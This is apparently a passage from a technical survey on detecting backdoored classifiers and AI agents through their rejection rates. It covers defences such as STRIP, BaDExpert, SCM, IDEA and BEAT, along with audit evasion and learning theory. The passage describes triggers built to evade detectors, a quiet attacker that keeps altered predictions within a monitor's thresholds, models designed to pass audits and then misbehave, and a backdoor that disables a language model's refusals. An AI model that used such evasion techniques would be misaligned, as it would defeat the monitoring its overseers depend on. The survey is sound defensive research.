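The tests used two image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and GTSRB (43 kinds of German traffic sign). The trigger was a white square of four by four pixels in the upper left corner. In most tests, the attacker could only add poisoned examples to the training data, equal in number to 1% of the clean ones. The victim then trained the network using ordinary training, adversarial training (which includes images altered to fool the network), or provable training (which also rewards the network for making the certifier's proof succeed). In one test, the attacker controlled the training and kept the network's answers on triggered images correct.

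The table converts their certified shares into rejection rates. Its last column applies the formula to a stream in which 3% of inputs are triggered.

| Images and training | Radius | r0 | s | Rise at π = 3% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.02 | 13.4% | 84.4% | 2.1 |
| MNIST, adversarial | 0.02 | 8.5% | 84.3% | 2.3 |
| MNIST, provable | 0.02 | 2.8% | 66.2% | 1.9 |
| MNIST, provable | 0.05 | 5.2% | 6.4% | 0.04 |
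| MNIST, attacker controls training | 0.05 | 5.9% | 100% | 2.8 |
| GTSRB, ordinary | 0.005 | 61.6% | 86.9% | 0.8 |
| GTSRB, adversarial | 0.005 | 43.6% | 82.5% | 1.2 |
| GTSRB, provable | 0.005 | 17.8% | 59.2% | 1.2 |

The certified share of triggered digits fell most when the attacker controlled the training, to 95 percentage points below that of an unattacked network. When the attacker poisoned 1% of the data but did not control the training, the largest fall was about 85 points, from 88.3% before the attack to 3.5% after it.

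On clean digits, the poisoned networks performed almost as well as unattacked ones. The certified share fell by at most six points, and in most cases by one or none. The drop was larger on traffic signs. With ordinary training, the certified share of clean signs fell from 46.7% to 38.4%, so the poisoning alone raised r0 by about eight points. An operator might have noticed this by comparing the network with an unattacked one, but without that comparison would have recorded 61.6% as the baseline. The high baseline also leaves less room for a rise, so the effect in the last column is the smallest of the three for traffic signs.

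The fourth row of the table matters most for monitoring. With provable training at the largest radius, the certifier rejected triggered digits at nearly the same rate as clean ones. The poisoning still caused wrong answers, as accuracy on triggered digits averaged only 8.8% across the five provably trained networks, one for each radius tested. Lorenz and colleagues suspect that such training pushes the network to give stable answers even where it has no good basis for them. An attempt to cause rejections can therefore instead produce wrong answers that the rule accepts, with almost no change in the rejection rate.

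The attack also worked against a second certifier and, less strongly, on a larger network, where the certified share fell from 50% on clean signs to 32% on triggered ones at a radius of 0.003. Existing defences did little against it. The backdoor evaded Neural Cleanse, as DeferBad did, because that program searches for a trigger that leads to one particular class, and this backdoor has no such class. Removing the three quarters of one layer's neurons that were least active on clean digits raised the certified share of triggered digits only from 15.6% to 38.0%.

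Lorenz and colleagues measured these rates on separate sets of clean and triggered images, without mixing the two into a stream or setting an alarm. The rates are still direct measurements of r0 and s for a backdoored classifier with a reject option, and they show that s can be many times r0.

### Other ways to induce rejections on purpose

An attacker may not need a backdoor to force rejections. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that schedule machine maintenance. A model predicts how long each machine will last, and the monitor sends the decision to a human if the prediction is physically implausible, such as a sudden rise in remaining life. Small alterations to the sensor readings, designed to trip the monitor, raised the share of queries sent to a human from 8% for clean queries to 96.1%.

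Arunkumar and colleagues call this kind of attack "loud". Rejection monitoring is based on their reasoning that a rejection rate far above the normal range across a fleet of machines is evidence of an attack. They suggest turning this monitoring into a sequential test with a controlled false-alarm rate, but they have not evaluated one.

The same experiments include a quiet attacker, who knew the monitor's thresholds and kept every altered prediction within the accepted range. On 100 simulated aircraft engines, the monitor never sent a decision to a human before the first harmful one went out. This attacker was idealised because it could set predictions freely within the limits of the sensor alterations. Even so, the contrast with the loud attack shows that s depends strongly on the attacker's goal.

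The organisation that runs the classifier may itself induce rejections. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to turn away certain applicants without openly refusing them. The lender modifies its model to be unsure about those applicants, so that the reject option sends them into a long review. This attack, which the paper calls Mirage, leaves the model's most likely answer correct, so an accuracy test does not detect it.

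In one test on credit data, the chosen group was people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a loan for home improvements. They made up 2.16% of the data. The model's overall accuracy was 91.71% before the attack and 91.78% after.

A monitor that compares the rejection rate with a baseline, r0, would probably miss Mirage. The group has no trigger and applies for loans from the first day, so its rejections are already part of r0. The rate would change only if the lender modified the model later or if the group's share of applicants changed.

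Rabanser and colleagues propose an audit that compares confidence with accuracy on labelled reference data. In a test with tree pictures, Mirage was set to lower the model's confidence on willows to about 19%, but the model still classified 92% of them correctly. A gap that large is suspicious, although innocent training errors can also produce one. A cryptographic proof shows that the confidence scores come from the lender's actual model, without revealing the model. The audit works only if the reference data include enough of the affected group.

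Who knows the reference data, and when, also matters. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, showed that a provider who sees the audit data in advance can build a model that passes a cryptographically sound audit and misbehaves afterwards. One such model scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on fresh data of the same kind. Their advice to use fresh data that are independent of the model seems just as relevant to the reference set in *Confidential Guardian*, although it was not among the nine earlier audit schemes they examined.

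Users can also try to force rejections through the questions they ask. *Selective Risk Certification for LLM Outputs via Information-Lift Statistics* (2025) considers attackers who do this to make a language model decline to answer on sensitive topics. It recommends tracking rejections by topic and flagging large shifts.

The rate formula shows why such a breakdown can help. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 daily road signs pass one camera, including all 30 triggered signs. The trigger share at that camera is 10%, compared with 3% overall. The attack adds the same number of rejections either way, but they are easier to notice at the camera, where there are about 15 ordinary rejections instead of 50. The operator should group inputs by something the trigger cannot alter, such as the camera, rather than by predicted class, which the attack may change.

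### What a higher rate proves

A branch of learning theory called *PQ learning* gives a general reason to treat a higher rejection rate as evidence that the inputs have changed. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, introduced it to handle new inputs that may differ from the training data in any way at all. P stands for the probability distribution of the training inputs and Q for that of the new ones. The learner receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled examples from Q. With high probability, it must then produce a classifier with a reject option that meets two conditions for a small number ε:

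- it accepts and misclassifies at most a fraction ε of inputs from Q;
- it rejects at most a fraction ε of inputs from P.

The second condition concerns the old inputs because no useful limit on rejecting the new ones is possible in general. If the new inputs look nothing like the old ones, a careful classifier should reject them all. A limit does follow once the two distributions overlap. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, state it in its simplest form:

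rejection rate on Q ≤ rejection rate on P + statistical distance between P and Q

The *statistical distance* (or total variation distance) between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of inputs. The rejected inputs are one such set, so their probabilities under P and Q differ by at most this distance. If a rule rejects a clean input with probability at most ε, it therefore rejects a new input with probability at most ε plus the statistical distance.

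A monitor can use the inequality to infer a minimum change in the inputs from a change in the rejection rate. If the true rejection rate has risen from 5% to 8%, the distribution of inputs has changed by at least 0.03. The inequality applies to true rates, so the operator first needs enough inputs to rule out chance as the cause of an observed rise. Even then, the change could come from an attack or a new camera. The rate formula is consistent with the inequality, because replacing a fraction π of clean inputs with triggered ones changes the distribution, and therefore the rejection rate, by at most π.

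Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues also proved that rejected inputs that are at most Λ times as common in the new stream as in the old one can make up at most a fraction Λr0 of the new stream, where r0 is the old stream's rejection rate. If r0 is 5%, rejected inputs that are at most twice as common as before can account for at most 10 percentage points of the new rejection rate. If that rate reaches 30%, at least 20 points must come from inputs that have become more than twice as common. Those inputs could contain a trigger that was rare or absent before the attack, but they could also contain a new road sign.

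These two limits hold for any fixed rejection rule. Keeping errors low on the new inputs as well requires a special learning method, and the first was *Rejectron*, also from *Beyond Perturbations*. It works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier, h, on the labelled examples.
2. Search the same family of classifiers for one that agrees with h on the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the new inputs.
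3. Reject every input on which the two disagree, since the training data cannot settle which is right.
4. Repeat the search on the inputs that remain, and stop when no such classifier disagrees with h on more than a fraction ε of the new inputs.

The method assumes that the true labelling function belongs to the family, so it is always one of the candidates. If h accepted and misclassified more than ε of the new inputs, the true function would disagree with it on those inputs and the search would continue. Rejectron also never rejects a training example, so it is unlikely to reject many fresh inputs of the same kind.

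The price is a large amount of data. With n labelled examples and n new inputs, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron rejects at most a fraction ε* of clean inputs and misclassifies at most 2ε* of new ones, where

ε* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n

Here d is the size of the largest set of inputs that the family of classifiers can label in every possible way, which measures the family's flexibility. For d = 10 and δ = 5%, the limit on clean rejections is about 9.9% with 100,000 examples and 1.2% with ten million. The value of d is far larger for neural networks. A matching lower limit shows that no other method can do much better in every case.

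Judging new inputs as a group can reveal repetition that can't be detected by judging each input alone. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues simulated an attacker who found handwritten letters that a classifier got wrong and submitted them repeatedly. A variant of Rejectron that needs no labels rejected mostly the attacker's letters and kept accuracy high. Inputs that share a trigger may form a similar cluster, but the experiment included no backdoor.

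Later work has made PQ learning faster but has not extended it to modern image classifiers. Kalai and Kanade's method trains classifiers, separately for each predicted class, to tell new inputs from old ones, and rejects inputs that are clearly new. Goel, Shetty and colleagues point out in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) that all earlier methods relied on steps that are too slow even for simple families of classifiers. They gave the first methods whose running time stays manageable as inputs gain features. Their guarantees cover families such as linear classifiers and small decision trees, and assume the training inputs follow a convenient distribution such as a Gaussian.

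### PQ learning with poisoned training data

Rejectron's guarantee depends on correct training labels. It still holds if an attacker adds correctly labelled examples, but an ordinary backdoor relies on incorrect labels. Suppose the training set includes stop signs with a yellow square that the attacker has labelled "speed limit", and h has learned to predict that label for them. The true labelling function assigns these signs the label "stop", so it disagrees with h on training examples.

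If a candidate disagrees with h on even one training example, Rejectron gives it a penalty larger than anything it could gain by disagreeing on every new input. A single poisoned picture that h has learned therefore rules out the true labelling function. The guarantee that the classifier will reject its own errors then fails, because the proof requires that function to be available.

Requiring the rule to reject few training inputs can help the attacker when some of those inputs carry the trigger. Let ρ be the fraction that do. If the rule rejects at most a fraction ε of inputs like those in the training set, it can reject at most a fraction ε/ρ of triggered inputs like those in the training set. With ε at 1% and ρ at 10%, the rejection rate on these triggered inputs, s, cannot exceed 10%. If ρ is only 1%, the limit is 100%, so it does not restrict s.

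A backdoor does not affect the inequality between rejection rates and statistical distance, because the inequality holds however the model was trained. It requires only that the same rule produce both rates. Rejectron chooses a new rule for each batch of inputs, so an operator using it would have to measure r0 again each time. If the rule is fixed, the operator of a backdoored classifier can still conclude from a higher rate that the inputs have changed, provided r0 was measured on inputs known to be clean. However, the inputs may have changed even if the rate has not.

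## Rejection rules designed to catch triggered inputs

An ordinary backdoor tends to make the classifier confident on triggered inputs, so a rule that rejects low-confidence inputs may accept most of them. An operator can add a second rule whose score directly measures the effects of a trigger. This rule should have a high rejection rate on triggered inputs, s, and a low baseline rejection rate, r0, because the gap between them determines how much an attack changes the overall rejection rate.

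Logging the two rules' rejections separately makes an attack's extra rejections stand out more, because the baseline is smaller. Separating rejections by camera helps for the same reason.

The rules differ mainly in how they provoke the classifier's reaction to a trigger that the defender doesn't know.

### Testing whether part of an input overrides the rest

Attackers usually want a trigger to work on any input they choose. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, turned this strength into a test. If a yellow square makes the classifier read every sign as "speed limit", it should still do so after someone blends the picture with a different one. A clean stop sign should become harder to classify after the same treatment. For each incoming image x, STRIP works as follows:

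1. Draw N images at random from a clean collection.
2. Blend each of them with x.
3. Classify each blended image and calculate the entropy of the prediction, Hₙ = −Σ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ, where yᵢ is the probability assigned to class i.
4. Average the N entropies.
5. Reject x if the average is at or below a cut-off.

Entropy measures how widely a prediction spreads its probability. It is 0 bits if one class has all the probability, 1 bit if two classes share it equally and about 3.3 bits if ten do. A prediction that gives one class 99% and another class 1% has an entropy of 0.08 bits. The formula doesn't check whether the N predictions agree. If the classifier confidently assigned every blended image to a different class, the average entropy would still be low and STRIP would reject a clean input.

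Gao and colleagues tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images for each of several triggers, with N = 100. With r0 set to 1%, STRIP rejected every triggered image in the CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign tests. On handwritten digits with a small square as the trigger, it rejected 98.15% of triggered images. The method is also fairly fast. Ten blended images were enough for the traffic signs and added about 6 milliseconds to a 4.6-millisecond classification.

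STRIP depends on the trigger working on any image. Gao and colleagues also built a backdoor that was meant to work on only seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. It succeeded on 98.2% of triggered images from those classes, but on only 12.4% of triggered trucks. Blending a triggered cat with a truck may therefore weaken the trigger's effect. Clean and triggered images still had different entropy distributions, but Gao and colleagues judged STRIP ineffective against this backdoor when the defender has no triggered examples from which to learn the difference.

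Later tests found many more attacks that STRIP misses. They mostly report the *AUROC*, the probability that a score ranks a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random clean one. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 50%. In the tests for *BaDExpert*, STRIP averaged 70.2% over 12 attacks on CIFAR-10. It reached 99.1% when the trigger was a small patch, but only 47.1% for a faint image spread over the whole picture and 49.8% for a slight warp. Blending can easily hide triggers that faint. An AUROC below 50% means that triggered inputs tend to look less suspicious than clean ones, so an attack could even lower the rejection rate.

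One version of STRIP cannot do better than chance against a trigger that Riaño, Picek and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Poisoning*, designed for spiking neural networks. These networks process pulses over time, and the inputs came from cameras that record each change in a pixel's brightness as a separate event. The trigger shifts the events in time without changing how many occur at each pixel. To use STRIP, Riaño and colleagues had to decide how to blend two such recordings. The version that fails adds up the events over time before blending, which makes a triggered recording identical to its clean original. Another version preserves the timing, so it at least exposes the network to the trigger. Riaño and colleagues also built a detector that examines only how the events are distributed over time, and it detected the triggers they tested.

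### Isolating the backdoor in a copy of the model

Unlike STRIP, which alters the input, *BaDExpert* alters the model. It takes a copy of the backdoored classifier and briefly trains it further on clean images with deliberately wrong labels. The copy, called the *backdoor expert*, soon loses most of its ability to do its normal task but still responds to the trigger.

The defender makes the expert by moving each label in a small clean set to the next class and fine-tuning a copy of the model at a low learning rate. A second copy, fine-tuned on the same images with correct labels, keeps the normal task and loses some of the backdoor. When an input arrives, the original model predicts a class, and the rule compares how much probability the two copies give that class:

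score = (probability from the correctly trained copy) / (probability from the backdoor expert)

The rule rejects the input if the score is at or below a cut-off. Suppose the original model labels a stickered stop sign "speed limit". The expert gives that label a probability of 0.95 and the other copy gives it 0.10, so the score is 0.10/0.95, or about 0.1. For a clean stop sign labelled "stop", the probabilities might be 0.02 and 0.97, for a score of 48.5. If the expert's probabilities were accurate for triggered inputs and the other copy's were accurate for clean inputs, the score would be a likelihood ratio. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test would then catch more triggered inputs at the same rate of false rejections. Fine-tuned networks rarely have probabilities that accurate, so the lemma is a reason to use the rule but does not guarantee how well it works.

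*BaDExpert* had an average AUROC of 99.0% across the same 12 attacks that often defeated STRIP, and its lowest was 96.1%. Rejecting the inputs it flagged reduced the average attack success rate from 97.2% to 5.1%. Accuracy on clean images fell by 0.9 percentage points, counting every false rejection as an error. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, no tested attack succeeded more than 4.9% of the time with the rule in place.

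These are the developers' own results from 2023. They also tried to defeat the rule by optimising the trigger after training so that the expert would respond to it less. The AUROC dropped to 87.0%, although the altered trigger also worked less often, on 73.5% of inputs. Unlike STRIP, the method requires the defender to have enough clean images and to be able to fine-tune the model, which rules out a classifier available only through a provider's interface. The main tests used 2,000 clean images. With 200, the AUROC against one attack was about 90%.

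### Setting the cut-off from clean inputs

To turn a score into a rejection rule, the defender must choose a cut-off without any triggered inputs to help. Gao and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to the entropies of clean images and put the cut-off at its lowest 1%. For one CIFAR-10 trigger, the mean was 0.97 and the standard deviation 0.30, which put the cut-off at about 0.28. The fit can fail in the tail, where the cut-off lies. For the digits with the square trigger, putting the cut-off at the lowest 0.05% gave a negative value. Entropy cannot be negative, so the rule would never have rejected anything.

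*Conformal calibration* avoids assuming any particular distribution. The defender calculates the scores of n clean inputs that played no part in building the rule, with higher scores meaning more suspicious (for STRIP, the entropy with its sign reversed). To reject at most a fraction α of clean inputs, the defender sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the one at position k as the cut-off:

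k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. The rule rejects a new input if its score is above the cut-off. With 999 clean road signs and α = 1%, k is 990, so nine of the calibration scores lie above the cut-off. If the next sign is also clean, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions in the combined ranking. The rule rejects the sign if its score is in the top ten, which has a probability of 1%. A 1% target requires at least 99 clean inputs. With fewer, k is larger than n and no calibration score is high enough to serve as the cut-off.

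The argument requires the calibration inputs and the new clean input to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their joint probability distribution is the same in any order. Independent draws from one unchanging distribution are exchangeable. Exchangeability generally fails if the calibration signs were photographed in summer and the new one in snow, or if the camera has been replaced. The rule may then reject far more than 1% of clean inputs even without an attack.

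Triggered inputs in the calibration set cause the opposite problem. Suppose 20 of 1,000 calibration inputs carry the trigger and have the 20 highest scores. A cut-off that rejects the top 1% of calibration inputs then falls in the middle of the triggered scores, and the rule accepts about half of all triggered inputs while rejecting almost no clean ones.

Even when the inputs are exchangeable, the 1% is an average over all the calibration sets the defender might have drawn. A particular set of 999 can easily give a true r0 anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.7% of clean inputs. That range is wide for a monitor that counts rejections, so the operator should measure r0 on more clean inputs instead of assuming that it equals α.

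A stricter version of the method limits r0 for the particular calibration set in use. In 2023, Xian, Wang and colleagues, in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, proposed choosing the cut-off λ so that

share of calibration scores at or below λ = 1 − α + √(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

If the clean inputs are independent draws from one distribution, r0 is then at most α with probability at least 1 − δ. With n = 1,000 and δ = 5%, the square root is about 0.043, so to guarantee a limit of 5%, the defender has to use a cut-off that only about 0.7% of the calibration scores exceed. Guaranteeing a limit of 1% would take more than 18,000 clean inputs.

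Combining several tests can also easily push the rejection rate on clean inputs above the target. Riaño and colleagues' timing detector has five features, each with a boundary at the 99th percentile of clean data. A rule that rejects an input when any feature crosses its boundary could reject up to 5% of clean inputs. Calibrating a single combined score avoids this.

### What the calibrated rules catch

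Calibration limits r0 for any score, even a useless one. Xian and colleagues point out that there can be no comparable guarantee for s without assumptions about the triggered inputs. They examined one case with strong assumptions, in which clean data follow a normal distribution, the classifier is linear and the defender knows the size of the trigger. If the attacker optimises the backdoor in this case, the resulting classifier is consistent with only one trigger, so the defender can work out the trigger and apply the best possible test for it.

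Triggers are not as easy to detect in real networks, so Xian and colleagues proposed a practical substitute, SCM. It measures how far the values computed just before the network's final layer lie from their average for clean inputs, giving more weight to directions in which clean inputs vary little. The table compares its AUROC with STRIP's on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs.

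| Attack | STRIP, CIFAR-10 | SCM, CIFAR-10 | STRIP, GTSRB | SCM, GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (small patch) | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Blended (faint image over the picture) | 61% | 96% | 80% | 90% |
| SIG (faint wave pattern) | 72% | 97% | 41% | 76% |
| WaNet (slight warp) | 39% | 93% | 54% | 99% |
| TaCT (works only on chosen classes) | 68% | 92% | 51% | 71% |
| Adaptive Patch (built to evade detection) | 76% | 98% | 33% | 87% |

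SCM is at least as good in every row, but AUROC is a poor guide to s at the low values of r0 that an operator would accept. Two scores with the same AUROC can catch very different shares of triggered inputs when r0 is 1%.

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *IDEA*, studied AI agents that receive an instruction and a screenshot and then decide where to click or what to type. A trigger on the screen makes a backdoored agent ignore the instruction. Their rule passes a suspicious step to a person before the agent acts, so it works like a reject option even though these agents are not ordinary classifiers.

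The rule first measures how unusual the agent's internal state is, with a distance much like SCM's. About 95% of clean steps pass this test, and the agent proceeds. For the rest, the rule makes two kinds of change. It substitutes up to four other instructions, which should alter the internal state a lot if the instruction controls the action. It also blurs up to four regions of the screen one at a time, to find out whether one of them has an unusually strong influence. Unusual clean screens also react strongly to such changes, so the rule compares each effect with its typical size on clean steps that are equally unusual. The results are two numbers: u, the excess influence of a screen region, and v, the shortfall in the influence of the instruction. They are combined as

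score = √(max(u, 0)² + max(v, 0)²)

A high value of either u or v raises the score, even when the other is low. This matters because triggers have different effects. When the trigger was a faint icon tiled over the whole screen, the agent still responded to new instructions, so v alone caught only 17.8% of those steps. When the trigger was a patch that the agent had learned to click wherever it appeared, u alone caught 43.5%.

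Kou and colleagues set the cut-off by conformal calibration and tested five backdoors in a model with three billion parameters. The table gives the share of successful attacks that the full rule caught.

| Trigger and effect | Target r0 = 1% | Target r0 = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Icon in a corner, fixed click | 100.0% | 97.8% |
| Pop-up banner, click on the banner | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Icon in a corner, types the attacker's text | 99.9% | 97.6% |
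| Patch in a random place, click on the patch | 96.2% | 70.2% |
| Faint icon tiled over the screen | 89.8% | 56.9% |

They also ran STRIP on these agents under a somewhat different procedure. It caught 93.7% of the attacks with the corner icon and a fixed click, at a false-rejection rate of 1.1%, but it caught at most 16.9% of the attacks with any other trigger.

The table leaves out triggered steps on which the agent ignored the trigger. With the randomly placed patch, the attack succeeded on 908 of 1,000 triggered steps. If the rule rejects the other 92 about as rarely as it rejects clean steps, s is about 87% rather than 96%. The difference hardly matters for preventing harm, but estimating the trigger share from the rejection rate requires the lower figure.

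Kou and colleagues chose the score's form after seeing results for these five backdoors, so they also tested it on two new ones. It caught 97.5% of successful attacks in one test and 88.3% in the other, with false-rejection rates of 0.9% and 0.8%. In each test a different simpler score did better, but neither did well in both.

The false rejections mostly matched the theory. Averaged over 20 random divisions of the data, the rule rejected between 0.6% and 0.8% of clean steps. In the worst division it rejected 7 of 298, or 2.3%. All the false rejections came from the unusual 5% of clean screens, of which the rule rejected about one in seven. A software update that made many screens unusual could therefore raise the rejection rate substantially. Kou and colleagues tested six harmless changes to the screens and did not see this effect, but none of the changes increased the share of unusual screens.

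### How many clean inputs to reject

A lower cut-off catches more triggered inputs but also rejects more clean ones, sometimes many more for each extra triggered input caught. When Gao and colleagues raised STRIP's r0 from 1% to 3% on digits with the square trigger, s rose only from 98.15% to 99.25%. If 30 of 1,000 digits carry the trigger, the change catches one more triggered digit in about every 3,000 inputs and rejects 58 more clean ones. It is worthwhile only if missing a triggered digit is at least 59 times as harmful as rejecting a clean one. Before an attack begins, the extra rejections bring no benefit.

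The best cut-off for stopping individual inputs may not be the best for noticing an attack. An example is the randomly placed patch from the *IDEA* tests, with 30 successful attacks among 1,000 steps. At a target r0 of 1%, the attacks raise expected rejections from 10 to about 39. At 0.5%, they raise them from 5 to about 26. The 0.5% target lets through nine attacks instead of one, but the number of rejections without an attack also varies less by chance, with a standard deviation of 2.2 instead of 3.1. Relative to that variation, the two increases are almost the same size. An operator who mainly wants a warning could therefore choose the lower r0 and give staff half as many false rejections to handle.

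In practice, r0 cannot be set arbitrarily low. At 0.5%, the cut-off in the *IDEA* tests depended on only one or two calibration scores for the hardest triggers, so Kou and colleagues claim reliable detection only at 1%.

### Limiting the triggered share of accepted inputs

Some operators care less about false rejections than about accepting triggered inputs. *SAFER* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a rule for text classifiers that limits the share of accepted inputs that are triggered. The paper calls this share the "false acceptance rate", but elsewhere that term usually means the share of triggered inputs that are accepted, 1 − s, which can be very different.

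Suppose a batch contains 800 clean reviews and 200 triggered ones, and the limit is 10%. A rule that accepts all the clean reviews can also accept 88 of the triggered ones (44%) and still meet the limit, since 88 of 888 is 9.9%. If only 3% of the batch were triggered, the rule could accept everything. A guarantee of this kind therefore doesn't ensure that s is high or that an attack causes any rejections.

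SAFER judges a whole batch at once. It takes an existing suspicion score, w, and estimates the probability that each input is clean:

L = (density of w among clean inputs × clean share of the batch) / (density of w in the batch)

It then accepts inputs in order, starting with those most likely to be clean, as long as the average of 1 − L over the accepted inputs stays within the limit. The first density comes from clean calibration data and the second from the batch.

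To estimate the share of clean inputs, SAFER calculates for each input the fraction of calibration inputs that look more suspicious. Among clean inputs this fraction is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about a tenth of them should have a value above 0.9. If a batch of 1,000 contains only 80 such inputs instead of 100, SAFER estimates that 800 inputs are clean. This also gives an estimate of the trigger share, π, which you can't get from a count of rejections alone. The estimate is noisy when few inputs are triggered, because at π = 3% the expected number above 0.9 falls only from 100 to 97, well within chance variation.

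Hu and colleagues proved that the limit holds as the calibration set and the batch grow without bound, if the score distributions are smooth and no triggered input looks as innocent as the most innocent-looking clean ones. Their experiments used batches with 20% triggered text and a limit of 10%. On three datasets and four kinds of trigger, triggered text made up 1.4% to 11.7% of the BERT classifier inputs that SAFER accepted, depending on the score. This share exceeded 10% in several tests, and in one of those SAFER also rejected almost half of the clean text.

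The same experiments show how poorly two of the earlier rules can transfer to text. After STRIP filtered the inputs to BERT, the triggered share was still between 19.3% and 19.9%. For restaurant and shop reviews with a rare word as the trigger, the published averages imply that STRIP rejected about 14% of triggered reviews and 11% of clean ones. When the trigger was an added sentence, SCM's distance score raised the triggered share slightly, to 20.6%, because it rejected about 7% of clean reviews and only about 3% of triggered ones. An attack would therefore have lowered the rejection rate under SCM.

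SAFER also makes rejections harder to monitor because its decisions depend on the rest of the batch. The same clean review might be accepted in one batch and rejected in another that contains more triggered text, so the rule has no fixed r0. An operator who wants to count rejections over time needs a separate rule with a fixed cut-off.

### Probing a language model's refusals

A backdoor in a language model may have no fixed target output. Instead, the trigger can switch off the model's safety training, so that it complies with whatever harmful request comes with the trigger. STRIP looks for one output that persists through changes to the input, and here there may be none. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probe Before You Talk*, found a way to test such a model using only its text output. Their method, BEAT, measures the trigger's effect on a request that the defender chooses:

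1. Choose a harmful request that the model reliably refuses, called the probe. One example asks for a program to break into a government database.
2. Sample the first ten words of the model's reply to the probe ten times.
3. Attach the user's input to the probe and sample ten more openings.
4. Convert the openings to vectors that represent their meaning, and calculate the distance between the two sets.
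5. Reject the user's input if the distance exceeds a cut-off.

The model still refuses the probe when the input is an ordinary question or a harmful request without a trigger. A trigger makes the model start to comply with the probe as well, which changes how its replies open. Detection was slightly worse with replies longer than ten words, because a model usually refuses in its first few words and then gives reasons that vary.

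Yi and colleagues tested BEAT in 28 combinations of model, trigger and set of harmful prompts, including the closed model GPT-3.5-turbo. The average AUROC was 99.6%. At a false-positive rate of 5%, BEAT caught all 100 triggered prompts in every combination. When the trigger was a sentence structure instead of words, the AUROC fell to 93.7%, perhaps because attaching the input to another request disturbs the structure. Using three probes raised the AUROC to 96.5%.

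These results depend on the model refusing the probe in the first place. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor of this type in five smaller models, with Shakespeare quotations as the trigger. They measured how often each model complied with 50 harmful requests.

| Model | Without trigger | With trigger |
|---|---|---|
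| Llama-1B | 78% | 84% |
| Llama-3B | 10% | 96% |
| Llama-3B-Instruct | 0% | 82% |
| Qwen-4B | 0% | 64% |
| Qwen-4B-Instruct | 0% | 56% |

In Llama-1B, which had no safety training, the trigger raised compliance by only six percentage points. BEAT would have little to measure, since most harmful requests already succeed without the trigger. Further safety training can also remove the difference between triggered and untriggered requests. After Li and colleagues trained Llama-3B on 50 examples of refusals, it complied with every harmful request, with or without the trigger. In the two Qwen models the trigger often failed, and a triggered input that doesn't change the model's behaviour may not change its response to the probe either.

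BEAT's method of choosing a probe doesn't fully protect against this problem. It picks the candidate whose replies are most alike, on the assumption that consistent replies are refusals. But a model that complies every time with the same cheerful opening would also give consistent replies. The operator should read the replies to the probe before relying on BEAT, and again after every model update.

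Li and colleagues conclude that a defence's effectiveness depends on both the model's architecture and its safety training. A rejection rate measured on one model is therefore weak evidence of the rate on another, even when the attack is the same.

### When theory allows a trigger to be detected

None of these rules has a guaranteed s against an unknown attack. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, asked under what conditions such a guarantee is possible. They describe a game with an attacker and a defender:

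1. The attacker chooses a function f from a known family and a distribution of inputs.
2. A random draw from that distribution becomes the trigger.
3. The attacker replaces f with another function from the family, f*, which must give a different answer on the trigger but may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender must detect the trigger when it arrives.

A family is *defendable* if the defender can succeed with high probability. Choosing the trigger at random gives the defender a chance, because the attacker cannot pick an input on which detection is especially hard.

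In one simple strategy, the defender draws m clean inputs, labels them with the suspect function, and trains a new classifier on them from scratch. The defender then rejects any input on which the new classifier and the suspect function disagree. Suppose ε is one in a million and m is 10,000. The probability that any training label comes from the backdoor is then at most 1%. If the new classifier would otherwise differ from f on 2% of inputs, it gives the wrong answer on a random trigger about 2% of the time. The rule therefore catches the trigger at least 97% of the time and rejects about 2% of clean inputs. *BaDExpert*'s correctly trained copy has a similar purpose, but it starts from the backdoored parameters and may keep part of the backdoor.

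The strategy needs enough examples to learn the function but few enough to avoid the backdoor. The number needed to learn the function grows with d, the measure of a family's flexibility that also appears in Rejectron's error limit. Christiano and colleagues proved that, with unlimited computing power, defence is possible when ε is small compared with 1/d and fails in general when ε is larger.

With realistic computing power, any family of functions that an efficient program can learn can also be efficiently defended. The reverse is false, since small decision trees, for example, are easier to defend than to learn. Circuits of manageable size, a family broad enough to include most practical programs, provably have no efficient defence under standard assumptions about a cryptographic method for hiding how a program works. This rules out an efficient general defence for everything a neural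 network could compute, although particular networks may still be defendable.

The game also doesn't cover a stop sign with a sticker chosen by the attacker, because such a sign is not a random draw from clean road signs. A classifier retrained on clean signs might still label the sign correctly and expose the backdoor, but the theorem gives no probability that it will.

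## Counting rejections in a fixed window and setting the threshold

The simplest monitor counts rejections in a *window*, a run of n consecutive inputs, and raises an alarm if the count reaches a threshold, c. Triggered inputs may raise the count very little, even if the rejection rule catches 90% of them. If 1% of inputs carry the trigger and the rule rejects 5% of clean inputs, the overall rejection rate rises only from 5% to 5.85%. The monitor needs thousands of inputs to distinguish a change that small from chance variation.

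### The threshold and the chance of detection

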